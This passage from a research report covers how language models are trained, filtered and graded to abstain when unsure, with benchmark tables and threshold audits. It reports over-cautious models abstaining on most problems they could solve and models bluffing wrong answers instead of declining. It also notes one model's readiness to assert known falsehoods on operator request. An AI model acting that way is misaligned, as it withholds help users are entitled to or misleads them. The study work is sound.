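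- A developer can first train the model on examples where "I don't know" is the correct reply. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with one such method, R-Tuning, using questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. The result can be excessive caution. On school maths problems, which were not part of the training, the R-Tuning model abstained 91% of the time, although the original model got 83% right.
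- Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, with a reward much like RLCR's. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the system. Training then includes no option to abstain, so the model can't collapse into it.

### Filtering the answers

The last remedy is a kind of filter, which Wu and colleagues tried after stating the threshold in the prompt failed. They trained Qwen3-4B to report its confidence, using the same reward as RLCR, and withheld answers whose confidence was below the threshold. On 100 very hard maths problems, about 59% of the released answers were right, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, compared with about 38% after ordinary training. The model trained to report confidence was also slightly more accurate without any filter, at 39.5% against 36.1%.

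They also tried filtering with the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. This worked even better on the maths answers, with about 68% of released answers right, but badly on obscure factual questions. With a 50% threshold, filtering by the critic's predictions correctly released or withheld only 24% of the factual answers, compared with 54% when filtering by the model's stated confidence. Withholding every answer would have been right 94% of the time, because the model answered so few of these questions correctly.

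A filter can also use a model that has had no special training. In a method called P(True), the developer shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The model gives every possible next word a score. If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", the estimated chance that the answer is right is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For z = 3, this is 95%.

These estimates are often too high, so the developer recalibrates them on questions with known answers. The usual method replaces z with αz + β, choosing the α and β that best fit the results. If α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, for example, z = 3 becomes 1 and the estimate falls from 95% to 73%. A filter with a 75% threshold would then withhold the answer. Recalibration with a positive α never changes which of two answers gets the higher estimate. The developer needs a learned selector to change that order. This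 is a model trained on many right and wrong answers to tell them apart.

Conformal abstention chooses the cut-off to guarantee a limit on the chance of releasing a wrong answer. In a standard version, the developer takes n labelled questions and finds the lowest cut-off at which the number of wrong answers released, k, satisfies (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is now that limit. With 499 questions and a limit of 5%, the filter may release at most 24 wrong answers. The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of labelled questions.

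This holds only if the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, so that every order of the questions was equally likely. The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that this share differs from the error rate among released answers. A filter that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets the 5% limit, but each answer a user receives has only an even chance of being right.

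### Comparing the two on one model

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions without web access. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned 0. They trained the model three times with each of four versions of this reward.

- Version A showed each question three times with the same threshold. The model made eight attempts each time, and the algorithm compared them in two groups of four.
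- Version B was the same, but the algorithm compared all eight attempts together.
- Version C showed each question once at each of three thresholds: 60%, 75% and 90%.
- Version D used the same prompts as C, but always calculated the reward as if the threshold were 75%.

Terven and colleagues had the untrained model give its best answer to every question, then filtered the answers using either P(True), with or without recalibration on 500 questions, or a selector trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. They tested the filters and the trained models at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used to train the models. The test questions were 2,000 new ones from TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and 500 from another collection, NQ-Open. The table averages results across the two thresholds, and its error rates cover only answered questions.

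| System | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Error rate | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Version A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Version B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Version C | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Version D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
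| P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than recalibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Its score was 0.018 higher, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026. Almost all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where recalibrated P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 21%, of which 11% were wrong. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for recalibrated P(True). Refitting P(True) with the selector's 8,000 labelled answers gave no improvement, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers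 that the original score missed.

The training results were inconclusive. All four versions made the model far more cautious than only telling it the threshold did, but only version C scored better than always abstaining on TriviaQA. Comparing larger groups, varying the thresholds and matching the reward to the stated threshold each improved the average score, but the 99% interval for each improvement included zero. Matching the reward to the threshold raised the score in two training runs and lowered it in the third. It also did not make the model follow the threshold more closely. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in version C and 2.2 in version D.

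On NQ-Open, no system scored higher than always abstaining. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA, and its confidence was too high on the new questions. At the 65% threshold, 46% of its answers were wrong, and the score is negative when more than 35% are. Some of those answers may have been right, because the automatic check accepted only exact matches to a list of answers. When a person reviewed a sample that included 62 responses marked wrong, 40 turned out to be right. With the reviewed grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it is better or worse than always abstaining.

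Each run used only 504 questions, half the number originally planned, and 252 updates. He and colleagues trained on 30,000 questions and went through them five times. A longer run might have given a clear result, but the reward may also have been a problem. He and colleagues tested the same reward, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, throughout a full training run, and their model hardly distinguished between thresholds. It needed the larger penalties early in training. The comparison therefore shows that a selector was the better use of a small training budget, but not what well-designed training could achieve with a large one.

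### Choosing between them

For most developers, a recalibrated filter is the sensible place to start. It needs only a few hundred labelled questions, it can't make the model collapse, and each user can choose a different threshold without retraining. If the filter withholds too much, as P(True) did at 85%, a selector is the next step. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, each selector took about 40 minutes to train, compared with two hours for each run that trained the model itself. Both kinds of filter add a scoring step to every answer.

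A filter can't improve a model's answers, but training can. TruthRL raised the share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% while also reducing errors. Training a model to abstain makes most sense when the penalty for errors is known and fixed and the developer has the resources for a long training run. On competition maths, whenever errors carried a penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher than a model that was trained to state its confidence and then filtered with a threshold.

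The evidence is mixed for thresholds that vary. He and colleagues compared their method with a filter on RLCR's stated confidence, using the same scores as Terven and colleagues. Over all test questions, the filter scored higher than their method with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 to 0.261). The RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so the filter let through the same answers at a threshold of 81% as at 89%.

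A developer who trains a model to abstain should track how often it answers questions it is known to get right, because the average reward can rise even as the model abstains on more of them. Whether developers train the model or filter its answers, they should test the system on questions from its intended use, and recalibrate it on those questions before release if its accuracy on the ones it answers is below t.

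## Grading models so that developers gain from abstention

Teaching a model to abstain usually makes it give fewer right answers, as it did in the TruthRL experiments. The model then drops in every ranking by accuracy, and customers use those rankings to choose models. So even a developer who knows how to reward abstention in training has a commercial reason not to.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which introduced the preprint of Kalai and colleagues' study, argues that new tests of hallucination (plausible but false statements) will not solve the problem on their own. One good test has little effect while hundreds of others give credit only for right answers, so OpenAI wants the main tests to be scored differently.

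### What the popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential tests score the answer "I don't know". They took the tests from four public leaderboards as of June 2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities combines five tests, and the Open LLM Leaderboard combined six, three of which are also in HELM Capabilities. The other two leaderboards each consist of a single test: SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

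Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help solve the user's problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer. Kalai and colleagues add that automatic graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

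The survey shows what the scores reward, but not how much they influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, presumably because it also got far fewer wrong. Accuracy isn't the only thing developers care about. Three of the four researchers who did the survey work or worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming other people's tests for the problem.

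### Putting the scores in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question includes its scoring rule. An examiner might write that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. An examiner who wants a best guess every time would write that only right answers earn credit. Ordinary tests have closed rubrics, so a model has to infer from the question alone whether it should guess.

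Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini ranked lower than o4-mini on the ordinary test because it declined more questions. With no rubric, it declined 63.2% of them. When told that only right answers counted, it declined 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. With the same instructions, o4-mini was slightly less accurate, at 20.2%, and it had already been guessing at nearly everything without them.

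### Would a developer adopt a fix?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make it worthwhile for a developer to adopt a simple three-step method of reducing errors.

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

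They tried it on all the SimpleQA questions with four models that their developers have since replaced: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the average score per question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses the penalty.

| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
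| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, by 3 to 13 points. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. Without a rubric, the check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed two-thirds of the errors for three of these models.

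With the rubric stated, the check raises the score at both penalties, and Kalai and colleagues found the same at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, abstaining can't raise the score, so they replaced the check with a prompt that chooses the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from having a second attempt, not from abstaining. Still, it means a developer could offer one system that abstains when errors are heavily penalized and loses nothing on a test of accuracy.

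Much of the incentive comes from the penalty itself, even when it is unstated. In the second column, the models were not told about the penalty, and the check still raised all four scores. It removed more wrong answers than right ones in every case, so a hidden penalty of about half a point would have been enough for the check to raise scores. The check adds less when the rubric is stated, because the models already abstain more. It adds 0.19 to Grok 4's score with a hidden penalty of 1 and 0.04 with a stated one. The main advantage of stating the rubric is that cautious models also get a fair test of how many questions they can answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy just from the instruction to guess.

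Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated the confidence required to answer. A program that declined every question would have scored higher.

### AA-Omniscience, a ranking that subtracts errors

Since late 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has run a test of factual recall that penalises errors. In the current version, models answer 3,000 private questions on business, law, health, software and other fields without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy and two other results.

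- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

Scores have risen quickly. Ravikumar notes that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero when the test began. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 33. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 on 27 October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it a day later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Since it gets 79% of the questions right, that score means it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other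 9%.

The most accurate models do not have the lowest hallucination rates. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, and its figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra, second in accuracy, has a rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A small model might do well on this measure because, as OpenAI's announcement explains, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

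More than a year after OpenAI argued that the main tests should stop rewarding guesses, its best model still gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on most of the questions it doesn't get right. That share is its hallucination rate. The result fits the theory that developers follow the scores, but it is weak evidence, because a high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model guesses too much. Suppose a model is 90% sure of every answer and is right 90% of the time. It should answer every question at any confidence threshold below 90%. Only 10% of its answers will be wrong, but its hallucination rate will be 100% because it never declines, while a program that declines every question will have a rate of zero.

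#### How much a developer gains

AA-Omniscience also counts towards Artificial Analysis's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models. In the version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on the test contributes 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra reduced its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% without losing any right answers, it would gain 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points. That would matter near the top of the index, where Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of the guesses it gave up would have been right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

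Developers further down the ranking have less reason to care about hallucination rates. In October, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points against 58 for the leader. A hallucination rate of zero is worth at most 5 points, so their developers would gain much more from improving coding or scientific work. Several of the index's other tests, including the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, still count only right answers.

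Another flaw of the index, which the net score avoids, is that it can fall when a model gives one more right answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong. If it correctly answered one question that it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, which adds 0.10 to the index. But the number of questions it didn't get right would fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), which subtracts 0.14, for a net loss of about 0.04.

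The same weights imply a more ordinary threshold for a less accurate model. A model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong gains from an extra answer when it is more than 67% sure. It is hard to justify a threshold that depends on the model's existing results, since those results don't change how much a wrong answer harms a user. Artificial Analysis could fix this by putting the net score in the index instead.

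### What developers publish themselves

Developers also report results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards use the same net score as AA-Omniscience. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests without web access, in which graders marked each reply as correct, incorrect or uncertain. On one test, a set of hard questions written by Anthropic's staff or contractors, 60.1% of the replies were correct, 12.9% were uncertain and 27.0% were incorrect, which gives a net score of about 33.

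The later card for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with 5.2, shows why it matters to subtract wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower. Accuracy alone would have made it look like an improvement. A net score on factual questions doesn't measure whether a model will assert something it knows to be false. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to do this when an operator's instructions asked it to.

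OpenAI used results from its 2025 system card for GPT-5 to make the same point about its own models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

OpenAI's table gives only the three shares, from which readers can calculate the net score. These shares differ by several points from those Kalai and colleagues later measured on the same test, but the models rank in the same order in both.

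### One penalty for every use

A net score penalizes an error as much as it rewards a right answer. That may suit a trivia game, but it is too lenient for drug doses and too strict for brainstorming. Equal weighting can also hide differences between models, as it does for two versions of Claude. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These figures imply that Fable 5 got 22.0% of all questions wrong and Fable 5.1 got 23.8% wrong. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change.

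| Penalty | Threshold | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65.4 | 67.2 | 79 |
| 1 | 50% | 43.4 | 43.4 | 67 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −4.2 | 43 |
| 9 | 90% | −133 | −147 | −29 |

A user who doesn't mind errors should prefer Fable 5.1 to Fable 5, and one who needs 75% confidence should prefer Fable 5. Fable 5.2 was tested on a revised version of the test, but the revision lowered scores slightly on average, so it can't explain the improvement. At a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 scores far better than it would by abstaining on every question, while the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored worse, though on a different test. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 still scores worse than it would by abstaining. None of these scores comes entirely from one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8,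 and the leaderboard lists Fable 5.2 with a similar fallback.

The simplest way to answer the objection is to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as Ravikumar proposes. Readers can then calculate the score for any penalty, as in the table. But these shares only describe how a model behaves under one set of instructions. A model that abstained more when told about a penalty of 9 would do better than the score in the last row, and measuring this requires a test that states several penalties.

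### Faulty answer keys

Any score based on an answer key includes the key's mistakes. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, which found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. When a question is ambiguous or its key is wrong, declining to answer may be the best reply. Accuracy scoring gives zero for declining but gives a point to a model that repeats the key's mistake.

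With a penalty for wrong answers, declining a faulty question no longer looks worse than getting it wrong, but a model that gives the true answer now loses points for it. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 6.5% of the questions and a model answers every question correctly. With a penalty of L, its average score is 0.935 − 0.065 × L, which is 0.87 with a penalty of 1 but only 0.35 with a penalty of 9. At thresholds above 93.5%, the model would score higher by abstaining on every question. Graders who want to test high thresholds therefore need answer keys with very few errors, which are expensive to produce.

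Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions when it updated AA-Omniscience in October. It keeps the main set private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking the answers. It publishes a smaller set, calibrated to give similar results, so that people can inspect some of the answers. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average. The public set is therefore a fair guide to the private set's difficulty, though it can't show whether every private answer is correct.

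### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam already asks models for their confidence and publishes their calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, no model had a reported accuracy above 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%. Its creators suggest that a high calibration error is a sign of hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination. They note that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error. They also point out that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding a doubtful answer is often better than giving it with a low confidence score.

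Calibration error also falls as models learn more, even if they become no more honest. A model that always claims to be certain has an error of 75 points if it gets 25% of the questions right, and 32 points if it gets 68% right. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 68% right on HLE-Diamond, the refined version of the exam. So a lower calibration error than in 2025 wouldn't by itself show that a model had become better at recognising its mistakes.

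An examiner who wants to keep the confidence question could score it with the RLCR reward. A model that always states 0% confidence would earn nothing, whether its answers are right or wrong. A model earns the full point only when its answer is right and it states 100% confidence.

### When nobody states a threshold

Open rubrics differ from ordinary use because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this as an advantage of closed rubrics. A developer could also exploit the difference by training a model to be careful only when the question mentions a penalty. The model's open-rubric scores would improve, but users who asked ordinary questions would get as many false answers as before.

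A grader can guard against this by also asking the same questions without the rubric and still penalising errors. Someone must then choose the hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest varying it with the harm a wrong answer would do, which would also test whether a model can tell serious questions from trivial ones, but they admit that harm is hard to assess. A business that builds a service on a model can write a confidence threshold into the model's standing instructions, as a hospital might for questions about doses. Users then don't have to specify one, but they are protected only if the model follows the instruction.

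## Testing whether a model follows the stakes it is told

A hospital that tells a model to answer dosing questions only when it is at least 95% sure needs to know whether the model follows that instruction. A high abstention rate doesn't show this, because a model may abstain often whatever threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) divides compliance into three requirements. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply, compare its chance of being right with the stated threshold t, and have a usable estimate of that chance. A model can meet one requirement and fail the others, so an auditor has to test them separately.

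### The audit

The auditor needs a few hundred questions with known answers. The model is first told never to abstain, so that the auditor has its answer to every question. The auditor then asks the same questions under several stated thresholds.

1. Count how often the model abstains at each threshold, with and without an extra line that names the abstention reply. If it abstains much more with the line, the plain rule had not made abstaining an available reply.
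2. Compare the decisions on each question as t rises. A higher threshold can turn an answer into an abstention, but no question that the model declined at a low threshold may be answered at a higher one.
3. Tell the model the probability that its answer is right and ask whether it would give the answer or abstain. It no longer needs its own estimate, so a failure suggests that it isn't comparing the probability with t.
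4. Check which questions the model declines. If it declined 200, take the 200 answers that another confidence measure, such as P(True), rates lowest, and count the right answers in each group.

Here is the consistency test for one question and three imaginary models.

| Model | t = 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers | Answers | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Passes |
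| B | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Passes |
| C | Abstains | Answers | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Fails |

Model A behaves like a predictor that is between 75% and 90% sure. Model C's abstention at 50% implies confidence below 50%, but its answer at 75% implies confidence above 75%, so no single confidence level fits both. Only six of the 32 possible patterns pass, so a model that tossed a coin at each threshold would pass 19% of the time. Model B passes but may be ignoring the threshold, so although the test can expose a failure, passing it doesn't prove that a model follows the stakes.

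The comparison in step 4 must be made at equal coverage because any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. In *I-CALM*, a study discussed below, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when a prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Its error rate on those questions was 12%, down from 68% with no such instruction, but it also withheld over 99% of its right answers.

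A prompt can also change the model's answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore separates the errors that a method corrects from those it avoids by abstaining. Only the second kind shows how well the model chose when to abstain.

### What happened when small open models read a threshold

Moon ran the audit on 12 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They came from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon also ran exploratory versions of the tests on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The rule used Kalai and colleagues' wording, in which abstaining earns t. The extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

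The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Plain rule, t = 50% | 75% | 90% | With the extra line, t = 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
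| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Under the plain rule, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, but models with much lower rates, such as Phi-4, hardly changed either.

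Under the plain rule, the checkpoints failed the consistency test on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 failed on 40%. The models always gave their most likely reply, so random sampling can't explain the reversals. The test cannot rule out that reading a different threshold changed a model's belief about the answer.

With the extra line, failures fell to 2%, but a model that declines nearly everything has few chances to fail. OLMo 3's behavior would even be compliant if it believed almost all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. That belief would be far too pessimistic, since a filter using recalibrated P(True) could pick out 46% of the questions, averaged over the checkpoints, and 71% of those answers were right.

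#### Supplying the probability

For the third test, Moon showed each model its own answer to each of 50 questions, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was right, and gave the rule. Raising t from 50% to 90% should change the decision when the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, and make no difference at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon measured how much this increase lowered the model's chance of giving its answer at the four middle values, then subtracted the drop at the other three. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

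The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the final OLMo 3 model scored highest, at 0.093. With a threshold of 50%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%, which is nearly right. With a threshold of 90%, that point was 68%, which is far too low. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate how they compare the stated probability with the threshold t.

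When the prompt contained no real question, the average rose to 0.18, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. Some of these models can therefore partly apply the rule in the abstract but stop applying it when the prompt includes their own answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its answer included, yet its abstention in the ordinary test rose by only 3 points.

#### Choosing what to decline

The fourth test was inconclusive. The answers the models declined were right more often than those P(True) would have declined, by an average of 6.8 percentage points, but individual checkpoints ranged from 29 points better than P(True) to 19 points worse. The models did slightly better on average than another measure, in which the model says beforehand whether it knows the answer, though the difference could be due to chance. Moon treats these comparisons as a warning about measurement because they also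 changed with the grader.

### Moving the threshold outside the model, or training it in

A filter can apply the threshold when a model doesn't. Moon released an answer only when recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, t. The filter released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, while models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at all three. With a right answer worth 1 point and abstention worth t, the filter scored 0.067 points more per question at the 50% threshold. The gain was 0.004 at 75%, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.006 at 90%.

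Those results depend on having labelled questions of the same kind. When Moon recalibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, the filter released 29% of the answers, of which only about 52% were right. This scored worse than abstaining on everything and 0.071 points worse than the "I abstain" line. When recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious, but at a 50% threshold it still beat the line by 0.104 points. A filter guarantees that coverage won't rise with the threshold, but the released answers may still not be accurate enough.

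Moon also tried to train the finished OLMo 3 model to follow thresholds, using 2,276 trivia questions. The training examples stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the target was to answer only when recalibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, which is more lenient and was not used in training. At 75%, also not used in training, it answered 1%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered about 94% at the 75% threshold.

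Training on four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never reversed a decision. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds did not match the rule behind its training targets closely enough. When asked for a short reply, it again answered 93% of questions. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because this was a single training run with more examples as well as more thresholds.

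Training the model's stated confidence instead went badly. In two of three runs, the trained model gave 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers. Both kinds of training worked better in a single run on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failures may be specific to OLMo 3 or to Moon's training method.

### Larger models

Studies of larger models find some of the same failures. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated scores. In one condition, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of hard science questions. When the prompt described a gamble with the same stakes and no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

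The models could therefore work out the stakes but didn't combine that reasoning with answering a question. Wu and colleagues got better decisions by splitting the work into three prompts: answer the question, estimate the chance of being right, then decide whether to give the answer or refuse. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05, still slightly below the score for refusing every question. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts.

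Wu and colleagues also found that when the penalty for errors was small, models scored lower on average if the prompt stated the stakes and offered a refusal than if it did neither. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a blind guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, but the models sometimes refused.

Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, checks whether a model's decision to answer or abstain matches its own stated confidence. Their ten models kept answering as the stated penalty rose to 100 points. On 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the choice its confidence implied only 26% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 62%, but partly because it was overconfident. A model that always claimed to be certain and always answered would score 100%.

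Telling the models to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. Even when the threshold was applied outside the model, all ten models still scored below zero at these penalties because their stated confidence was too high. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise describe the leading models they tested as "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in a prompt.

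Kumaran and colleagues got the clearest response to a stated threshold. They varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and all four of their models abstained more as it rose, but didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the right point. GPT-4o's behavior fits a formula in which it is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is about 1.8 times its confidence minus 98, both in percent. So with 80% confidence and a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time, even though the instruction told it to answer. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. The prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing adviser for help, which may have made abstaining more attractive.

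RiskEval's lack of a stated threshold can't fully explain the weaker response it found, because Moon's prompts stated one and the small models still didn't respond to it. Model size probably matters too. Kalai and colleagues' four leading models abstained more as t rose, and Moon found that in three model families the larger model responded more when given the probability. Under the plain rule at 75%, OLMo 2 32B also scored better than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did.

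#### Penalties and rewards for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) separately varied the stated payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. After every abstention, they asked the model for its best guess, which shows how many right and wrong answers it had withheld. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with the confidence each set of payoffs requires.

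| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Errors withheld | Right answers given | Error rate among answers |
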